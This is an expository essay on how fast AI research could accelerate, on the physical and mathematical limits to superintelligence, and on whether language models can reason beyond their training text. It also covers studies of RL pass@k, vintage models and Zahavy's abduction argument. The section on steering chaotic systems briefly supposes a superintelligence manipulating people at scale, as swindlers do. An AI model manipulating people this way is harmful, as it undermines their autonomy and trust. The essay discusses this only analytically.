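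The usual reply is that better AI also means more researchers. Whether this is enough depends on two numbers. Let m be the factor by which each doubling of AI efficiency multiplies research effort, and h the factor by which it raises the effort needed to keep up the same pace. Then:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × h / m

If AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort, so m is 2. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If h is 1.5, the second takes nine months and the third about seven, and in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, though shortages of chips or energy would stop the doublings much sooner. If h is 3, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though research effort doubles each time.

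Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply that h was only about 1.15, because research productivity fell by about 13% in the two years that each doubling took. For the whole economy, h appears to have been much higher, since overall efficiency has doubled only about twice since the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold. Nobody knows h for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates that AI's algorithmic efficiency grows about tenfold a year and that the number of staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. If staff were the only input, h would be between 1.2 and 1.4, which would favour acceleration. But research also uses growing amounts of computing power for experiments, and the estimates of efficiency since 2024 are uncertain.

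The value of m is uncertain too. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole process at most five times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says that tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could become a more important limit. These limits make endless acceleration very unlikely, but a large acceleration is still possible.

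### Who would hold the new knowledge

Cotton-Barratt also asks where discoveries from automated research would be stored. If they go into public papers, as many AI-written proofs have, anyone can check them and use them in further work. If a company keeps them in a private database, its staff and models can build on them while everyone else has to rediscover them. Genewein and colleagues expect that models' work for millions of people could become a valuable source of training data, which may give companies with many users an advantage.

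Discoveries may also exist only in a model's weights, as AlphaZero's did. DeepMind published some of AlphaGo Zero's games, so players could study its moves but not the reasons for them. Knowledge in weights is a bit like tacit knowledge, except that anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly. Whoever controls the file can use the knowledge without being able to explain it, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

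OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and publicly report signs of recursive improvement. Its own reports give success rates and spending, which help outsiders judge how fast the cycle is running. Outsiders would need much more detail to learn what discoveries the cycle has produced.

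## How much room there is above human reasoning

However fast the knowledge production cycle runs, a system can surpass people only as far as the tasks allow. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no system can play it better. Go programs became much stronger than the best professionals, although nobody knew beforehand how much improvement was possible. People disagree about which of the two games reasoning in general resembles.

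### People as universal explainers

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory. He starts from the result that any machine able to carry out a certain small set of operations can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Brains can carry out these operations, because people can work through programs by hand. If thinking is a kind of computation, no machine can have a thought that brains could never have. People have used technology to add to their speed and memory since they invented writing, and they can use the machine's own technology in the same way.

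A mind that can run any program may still be unable to come up with it, so Deutsch needs a second claim, about how minds create ideas. He thinks people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising the guesses, and that a mind either can do this or can't. According to The Deep Dish's *book review the beginning of infinity*, Deutsch's 2011 book concludes that a mind with this ability has no limit on what it can explain. People would then be "universal explainers", and a superintelligence would be like a very fast person with a very good memory.

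The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. Just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics, he thinks extraterrestrials might understand something that people never could, even with extra hardware added to human brains. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch responds that any special part of an alien brain would still be a computer that exchanges signals with the parts around it. He argues that an artificial device could therefore do the same job, and a person could have one fitted.

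### The gap between chimpanzees and people

Those who expect a lot of room above human reasoning often point to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2017) repeats Yudkowsky's argument that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees don't do physics. If a moderately bigger brain with better algorithms made that much difference once, another such step might make as much difference again.

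Deutsch thinks this kind of leap can happen only once, when a mind becomes universal. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. The comparison with computers gives his view some support, because a programmable computer can do things that a simple adding machine never could, and giving it more built-in instructions only makes it faster. The comparison is less helpful for ideas, because an explainer has to find new ones, while a universal computer runs the programs it is given. Nobody has shown that a mind able to find some explanations can find them all. A reader quoted in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* adds that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, while people have limited memory and can't wipe and reload their brains.

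### What universality implies in practice

Even if Deutsch is right, his principle implies very little about performance. Suppose a universal computer that can make a billion comparisons a second has to sort a billion names. If it compares every name with every other, it needs about 5 × 10^17 comparisons, which take 16 years. If the same computer sorts small groups and then merges them, it needs about 30 billion, which take half a minute.

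Anyone can learn the faster method in an afternoon, which supports Deutsch's view that people could come to understand whatever a machine discovers. But a system that kept finding such methods years before anyone else would still exceed human reasoning in every way that matters to a competitor.

Differences between people suggest the same conclusion. Patel mentions a survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults had the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, total a bank deposit slip. He asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says that almost all of them could learn to, and that "software", meaning their culture, interests and earlier learning, holds them back. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to study. Patel objects that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families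 correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that some unmeasured trait might lead both families to treat the twins alike, which seems a strained explanation.

Even if Deutsch is right, there could still be plenty of room above human reasoning. On his view, a person who can't total a deposit slip is a universal explainer, and so is Deutsch, the founder of quantum computing. A machine could therefore be as far above Deutsch as he is above that person without contradicting his principle.

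### What experts do and how a machine could do it better

Sotala uses research on human experts to estimate what a machine could improve. A fire officer who sees a typical garage fire recognises it and knows at once what to do, while a novice has to deliberate and often gets it wrong. In an unfamiliar situation, the officer mentally simulates what would happen, such as where a rescue harness would press on a trapped person. Expertise therefore combines a large store of patterns with the ability to use them in simulations, which is close to the division between K and c.

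According to the psychologist Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, people's mental simulations usually have about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory can't hold more. One professor predicted fairly well how Poland's change to a market economy would go, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His main mistake was about unemployment, which rose more slowly than he expected because the government was slower to close failing factories than it had said it would be. A program could include the government's caution as a fourth cause, along with thousands of others.

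Forecasting contests suggest that moderately better thinking can help a lot. In psychologist Philip Tetlock's project, forecasters gave probabilities for political events and received Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, the best participants, or "superforecasters", averaged 0.25 and the rest 0.37. A forecaster who always gave 65% to what actually happened would score about 0.25, and one who always gave 57% would score about 0.37. Luck must explain part of this gap, since the project chose the superforecasters for their good scores, but they did even better the next year. They were also as accurate 300 days ahead as the others were 100 days ahead. Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others.

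Some fields offer much less room to improve on human reasoning. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Practice makes people expert only if the field has stable patterns and they find out quickly whether they were right, so weather forecasters become good at their jobs while parole officers and stockbrokers mostly don't. But more capable reasoners can sometimes find patterns where others saw none, as happened with weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

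Sotala also argues that it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence stopped being useful at just the level that human biology allows. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, run on little energy and send signals through slow neurons, and these limits are unrelated to how hard physics is. Within the human range, more ability still seems to help. In a long-running American study of gifted children, 3.8% of those in the bottom quarter of the top 1% later earned patents, compared with 7.5% in the top quarter and 19% in a group selected at one in 10,000. Opportunity and choice of career also affect these numbers. The argument is good evidence that there is some room above human reasoning, but it doesn't show how much.

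### Hard problems with easy approximations

Some limits apply to every reasoner. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places, and Deutsch concedes that people could not solve some instances of it in the age of the universe. Machines probably could not solve them in that time either.

A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Finding a round trip that visits every city on a list within a given distance is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

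This concerns exact answers in the worst case, and a good answer to a particular case may be much easier to find. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the best. Proving that it was the best took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years on a single computer. A superintelligence might have found that proof much faster, but it could not have found a shorter route.

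Other problems are also hard to approximate. In 3-SAT, the solver has to choose yes or no for many variables to meet a list of conditions. Each condition lists a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has the listed value, so coin flips meet seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than seven-eighths, even when all the conditions can be met together. For some other problems, such as guessing a password, an answer that is 99% right is usually worthless.

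Limits that people believe in but haven't proved can turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced 3-SAT algorithms fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow such algorithms must be. For over 60 years, the fastest known method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, took about n × log n steps for a signal of n points. OpenAI reduced this to about n × √(log n), according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, and proved a matching lower limit for the same type of circuit. For a million-point signal, the two formulas differ by a factor of about 4.5.

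### Two proved ceilings

Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications by the school method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* calculates that applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix cuts the count from 1.07 billion to 282 million. Later methods lowered the exponent of n from Strassen's 2.81 to about 2.37. The only known lower limit was 2, because the answer has n² entries. Alman and Li (2026) note that researchers frequently conjectured that 2 was the true value.

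An OpenAI model has now proved that it is exactly 9/4. In October 2026, the company published a method whose exponent comes as close to 9/4 as anyone likes, and in November a proof that no exact method can do better:

multiplications and divisions needed ≥ n^(9/4) / 2

For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, this gives a minimum of about 3 million multiplications, even if additions aren't counted. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) describes the proof as an argument by contradiction. A method with a smaller exponent could be used to shrink the circuits that check several separate lists for repeated entries below the minimum size set by an earlier theorem, so the method can't exist. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2. But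 the proof checker Lean has verified OpenAI's result for circuits that don't use division, which makes Sun's claim very hard to believe.

No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit, but there is still room for improvement within it. In 2025, AlphaEvolve multiplied 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. The new formula gives a minimum of only 12 at that size, so it doesn't settle whether 47 is possible. The proof also covers only exact methods that work for every matrix. An AI designer could instead use approximate arithmetic, choose matrices that are mostly zeros, or invent a network that needs less multiplication.

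The other ceiling concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that look almost the same. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that for a 13-by-13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A standard shortcut gives the determinant of a matrix that size in fewer than a thousand multiplications. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the formulas that can be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent.

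On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of Valiant's conjecture that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix grows faster than any fixed power of n. For a 100-by-100 matrix, a well-known method for the permanent takes roughly 10^32 steps, compared with about 300,000 for the determinant. A better method may exist, but none can make the permanent as easy to compute as the determinant when n is large. Here too, approximation avoids much of the difficulty. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in the early 2000s that if no entry is negative, a fast randomised method can estimate the permanent as closely as anyone wants.

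### Limits from logic and physics

Genewein and colleagues list several more limits on a superintelligence. One comes from logic. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite. Kurt Gödel had already shown that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. These results apply equally to people, so they don't prevent a machine from being far better than people at solvable problems.

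Physics limits speed and energy. A signal takes at least 33 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, which is a long time for a computer coordinating distant copies of itself. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, though today's chips use far more. Physics also rules out some arrangements of matter. Genewein and colleagues caution that no one can tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

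### How far ahead anyone can predict

Prediction has a ceiling that is often much closer. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is off by δ₀, the error after time t is about

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, so the prediction horizon is

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

An error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, in a time of 1/λ. Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely makes Δ/δ₀, the ratio of the tolerance to the initial error, a million times larger, but it extends the forecast by only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, of these error-growth times. If 1/λ is one day, the forecast extends by about two weeks.

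Pinball, one of Heninger's examples, shows how quickly small errors can make prediction impossible. Round bumpers scatter balls that arrive on slightly different paths. If the ball travels about 10 centimetres between bumpers, and its centre is 5 centimetres from a bumper's centre when they touch, each bounce multiplies an error by about five. An error the width of an atom then grows to the width of the ball in 12 bounces. Measuring a million times more finely would add only eight or nine bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both the position and the speed of an 80-gram ball precisely enough to predict its path much beyond 20 bounces.

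The same thing happens with the weather. Heninger and Johnson write in *superintelligence is not omniscience* that after about ten days, detailed forecasts are less accurate than historical averages for the place. A superintelligence could probably improve on this, but only up to a limit. It could also predict averages and probabilities, which stay stable in simple chaotic systems even when individual events don't. In messier systems, the probabilities also drift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the human brain is partly chaotic, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for long.

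### Steering without predicting

The usual reply is that a capable agent doesn't need to predict a chaotic system if it can steer it or stay out of its chaotic parts. An expert pinball player resets the error by catching the ball on a flipper, holding it still and aiming again, rather than working out 20 bounces in advance. If a machine could see the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and correct its path after every bounce, the error would never grow much beyond half a millimetre, however long the game lasted.

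Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA sent ISEE-3, a spacecraft already in orbit, to a comet using little fuel, because the combined gravity of the Earth and Moon amplified small changes in its path. Sometimes it is enough to prepare for every outcome, as a builder does by putting a good roof on a house without knowing which day it will rain.

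An agent can also do well on average without foreseeing any single result. If it has a 55% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent even-money bets, it has a better than 99.9% chance of finishing ahead. Human swindlers succeed without a precise model of anyone's brain because they can approach many people and need only a few to respond. Chaos in the brain therefore offers little protection against manipulation in general, though it might protect a particular person whom the system could no longer observe.

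This reply greatly weakens the case that unpredictability would keep a superintelligence close to the human level, but it has limits. Steering a system requires regular observation and some means of acting on it, and an agent that loses contact for longer than the prediction horizon also loses control. The agent's interventions must also have larger effects than the errors in its knowledge, or it can't tell which way they will send the system. This is why nobody could use a butterfly to choose next month's weather, even though a butterfly may change it. Steering is harder when other people resist, since they can watch for the effects and correct them. If someone decides by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence couldn't predict the choice better than chance.

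## What language models can work out beyond what they were taught

Language models can do more than rearrange the human-written text they learn from. The proofs of November 2026 show this, since no book or paper contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to copy. Where the ability to find such proofs comes from is less clear. Reinforcement learning might create it, or pretraining might already have put it in the network, so that reinforcement learning only makes it easier to use. In the second case, human writing would largely determine what a model can work out, and more reinforcement learning would soon stop helping.

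### One try and many tries

Researchers study this by comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with a copy that has also had reinforcement learning. They give both the same problems and count how many each solves in one try and in many. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

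A model's score on a test is its average success rate across the problems. Suppose a test has ten problems, and the base model solves each one in 5% of its tries. The trained copy solves six of them in 90% of its tries and never solves the other four. With one try per problem, the base model scores 5% on average and the copy scores 54%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the copy solves only six.

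Yue, Chen and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models in one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote, and the range of solvable problems often narrowed during training. Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new ways of reasoning.

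The training method may explain this. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful answers, so if all the model's answers to a problem are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries and writes 16 answers at a time, all 16 will be wrong 99.8% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the problems that most need new reasoning. Training also makes the model's answers less varied, so a rare approach that used to work may disappear. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems at risk are those that the base model solves unreliably, because it has little ability to lose on problems it can't solve at all.

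Success in many tries is a generous standard, though. A program that types random characters will eventually write any given proof, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. If training raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in two, it has supplied about 19 bits of guidance, even if the base model would have succeeded after a million tries. The standard also counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one.

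Longer training has given different results. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed at every attempt, although on some mathematics tests the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training can also teach a model to solve problems its base model can't, if the training problems come in a suitable order. AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case, because it gained all its skill through reinforcement learning. It always played an opponent as strong as itself, and every game had a winner, so it never ran out of successes to learn from.

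### Four tokens in a hundred

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact places where training helps. They compared a base model with four billion weights with a copy trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% in one try and the trained copy solved 19.3%. They then had the two models write answers together. At each step, each model picked its most likely next token given the text so far. The base model wrote the next token when the picks matched, and the trained model's pick was used when they differed.

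The models differed at only about 4% of positions, yet the joint answers were right 18.4% of the time, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The later choices mattered more. Replacing them with the base model's own most likely token at the same positions gave only 14.7%, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit either.

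With 256 tries, the joint method solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. The base model's varied answers therefore still included solutions that training had made harder to reach.

These results suggest that the base model could already carry out most of the steps, and that training taught it which step to take next. This is not a small contribution. The joint answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, and the trained model made roughly 250 choices in each, or about one every 25 tokens. A club player would win many more games if a grandmaster chose one move in 25, and those choices would reflect real chess knowledge. The study used a small model and far less training than the leading companies do, so it suggests only that short training mostly improves how a model chooses among steps it can already take. The Nvidia result and AlphaGo Zero count against treating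 this as a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

Pretraining still strongly affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites results in which the same kind of reinforcement learning helped Meta's Llama models less than Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Combining what was learned separately

Many discoveries combine things that somebody already knew. In 2024, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested a simple case by training models on invented facts, such as whom a person had married and where the spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents and the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance at naming the spouse's birthplace. They could often answer correctly if they wrote down the spouse's name first. A model can therefore have learned two facts without having combined them,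 and a little intermediate reasoning may be enough to do so.

Language models sometimes combine scattered facts during training. In the same year, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed city labelled with a code number. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris, although no single distance was enough to identify it.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's ability to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of mathematics problems joined into one longer problem. The models then attempted chains of three problems, longer than any they had trained on. For a model with four billion weights, accuracy rose from 40.3% with ordinary training to 69.4%, and for one with 30 billion, from 58.5% to 78.4%. If the problems in a chain are equally hard and failures are independent, the smaller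 model's success rate per problem rose from about 74% to 89%, a modest gain that compounds over the chain.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that such training reduces a model's bias towards combinations that were common in its training data, which may explain part of the benefit. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes three other difficulties that come with longer chains: continuing for more steps than in training, switching from one skill to another, and using a result from much earlier in the work.

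### Discoveries and mistakes

A model that goes beyond its training text will sometimes be right and often be wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) links both outcomes to facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 30 of 100 documents each state a fact that appears nowhere else, roughly 30% of further documents would probably contain something new. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, will therefore put a similar share of its probability on statements it has never seen.

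Most unseen statements are nonsense, but some are plausible candidates. Let μ be the share of facts seen once. Let α and β be the lowest and highest probability that any plausible candidate is true, and let ρ be the share of the model's unseen statements that are not even plausible. For a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, and leaving out small correction terms,

α × (1 − ρ) × μ ≤ chance of a discovery ≤ β × μ

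With μ = 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 1.5% and 15% of the model's statements would be discoveries. If one plausible guess in five is true, the model makes four mistakes for every discovery, and someone has to tell them apart.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by asking models for chemical formulas with given properties and for changes to DNA that would produce given patterns of gene activity. They counted an answer only if it matched a result from after the models' training data ended. Models trained on more facts that appeared only once in the data made more discoveries, across two model families and several thinking budgets. This is good evidence that language models can find true things that nobody told them. However, a new formula fits into a kind of chemistry that people already understand, while general relativity required physicists to think differently about space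 and time.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for that larger kind of discovery by training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He made the proposal at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Chinese science journalist 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*.

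The choice of cutoff year matters because Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, and used it in 1911 to argue that gravity bends light. A model trained on all the physics of 1911 would start with the central insight and have to find the mathematics and the final equations. A 1906 cutoff would make the task much harder because the model would have to find that insight too. These papers were also in German, so a model trained only on English books might learn very little of their content.

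In academic versions of the test, a committee chooses a breakthrough without telling the system's developers, collects the knowledge that existed beforehand, and describes the puzzles of the day without hinting at which clues turned out to matter. The system can ask for experiments, and gets the results if people could have done them at the time. Providing these results would partly answer the objection that nobody in 1680 could have found general relativity without later measurements.

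A modern model can't take the test simply by pretending to know less. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. One case set special relativity against the older approach of Hendrik Lorentz. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, Lorentz kept the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, and proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to make it undetectable. The model was right in 87% of trials when the cases had their real names, but in only 48% when the researchers renamed everything. Guessing would give 50%. The exception was relativity, which the model always got right because it recognised the formula. There were only five cases, so the percentages are rough, but they show how easily a model's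 memory of the answer can be mistaken for judgement.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, similarly turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms. The relativity case suggests that removing the terms may not be enough when the shape of an equation reveals the answer. Vintage language models avoid this problem because their training data doesn't include the discovery.

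### Machina Mirabilis

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a vintage model called Machina Mirabilis, with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. 张 reports that Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. For general relativity, Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift.

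When asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and it failed most of the time. According to 张, it could write plausible-sounding physics but was mostly imitating its sources, without grasping how the phenomena were related.

The sentence about pulses is not yet a theory. Einstein's explanation in 1905 gave an equation:

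greatest energy of an electron = h × f − W

Here f is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant, and W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. The equation predicts that brighter light releases more electrons but does not increase their maximum speed. A model that reached and explained this prediction would have rediscovered something, but one that only mentions pulses may just have found a likely phrase, particularly since Newton had argued much earlier that light consists of particles.

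Even a much smaller model can produce such phrases. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million weights whose astronomy came only from texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves, but could not keep up a consistent explanation over several sentences. The researchers suspect the main problem was the model's small size rather than a lack of relevant ideas.

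Size was probably a problem for Machina Mirabilis too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
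| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Machina Mirabilis did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of them may assume modern knowledge, and modern wording also puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. On a different test, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% when the researchers rewrote the questions in old-fashioned prose. Even so, Machina Mirabilis scored too low for anyone to expect it to discover relativity, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence about what a better model could do.

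### talkie and its modern twin

The largest vintage model in the table, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court records. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing. Comparing the two shows how much the choice of text matters.

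On average, the twin did better on standard tests, but the gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and simple numerical tasks. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the subjects that old texts cover and from bad scanning. Conventional software misreads many letters on old pages. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on its output therefore achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raise this to about 70%.

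The most informative experiment used Python, a programming language from 1991. The researchers showed vintage models a few example programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 tries at each problem. Larger models solved more problems, but their correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

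That was only one character, but it was correct. The model seems to have understood that subtraction undoes addition and applied this in a programming language that did not exist when its training texts were written. Its modern twin, which was trained on plenty of code, did far better. A few examples can therefore let a model use an old idea in a new setting, but at this size they are far from a substitute for what the twin learned in training.

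Leakage makes positive results harder to trust. Although its developers filtered the texts by date, talkie has picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Date filters can miss later text because old books may have modern introductions and library records may give the wrong year. Luo and colleagues traced their own model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a journal that the library had filed under the year of its first issue. Even a little leakage can cause trouble. If one token in 10,000 of talkie's training text came from after 1930, that would be 26 million tokens, or about 200 books, and a single good textbook could explain relativity or quantum mechanics.

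Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. During talkie's training, a modern Claude model scored its answers and another wrote one side of its practice conversations. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by training TypewriterLM on answers that used only words from an old source passage, apart from common words such as "the".

### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the obstacle is more fundamental than size or bad scanning. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) uses a distinction between three kinds of reasoning that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, such as calculating an orbit from the law of gravity. Induction finds a rule in many observations. Abduction proposes a cause that would explain something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction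 and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produced general relativity.

The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that Zahavy's claim concerns only one type of abduction. Zahavy thinks models can't invent an explanation for which no words exist yet, but they can already choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease.

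General relativity is Zahavy's main example because there was so little data to learn from. Newton's theory fitted almost everything, and astronomers blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. It also could not have deduced the theory's starting assumptions, since deduction has to begin from assumptions. Einstein found the key one by imagining how it would feel to fall from a roof, and Zahavy argues that a system trained on text has no such experience.

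Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the equations, and that a model might notice by itself that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism. On this view, the 1911 test would mostly measure abilities that Zahavy already grants models, because the literature of 1911 contains Einstein's insight about acceleration.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar complaint in 2025 from personal experience. He got excellent marks at school but turned out to be a mediocre researcher who could invent only minor variations on known theories.

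There was more evidence for general relativity than Zahavy allows. By 1911, experimenters had shown that the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity acts on agree to about one part in a billion. In Newton's theory, this is a coincidence. If the ratio of the two masses could have been anything within a wide range, so that a match this close had about one chance in a billion, then a theory that requires them to be equal gains about 30 bits of evidence over one that only permits it. A reasoner that looks for unexplained coincidences would have had strong evidence for such a theory, even though Newton's predictions were nearly perfect.

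Zahavy could reply that these bits help only once somebody has thought of the theory. But a system could propose thousands of ideas, most of them bad, and reject those that fail a calculation. Einstein worked partly this way after 1912, when he tried and abandoned several sets of equations. Uzunoglu and colleagues also think that discoveries often come from abduction, and some of their models' guesses matched later results. The possibility of guessing and checking weakens Zahavy's argument but doesn't refute it, because guessing will fail if there are too many possible theories or the system never proposes the right kind.

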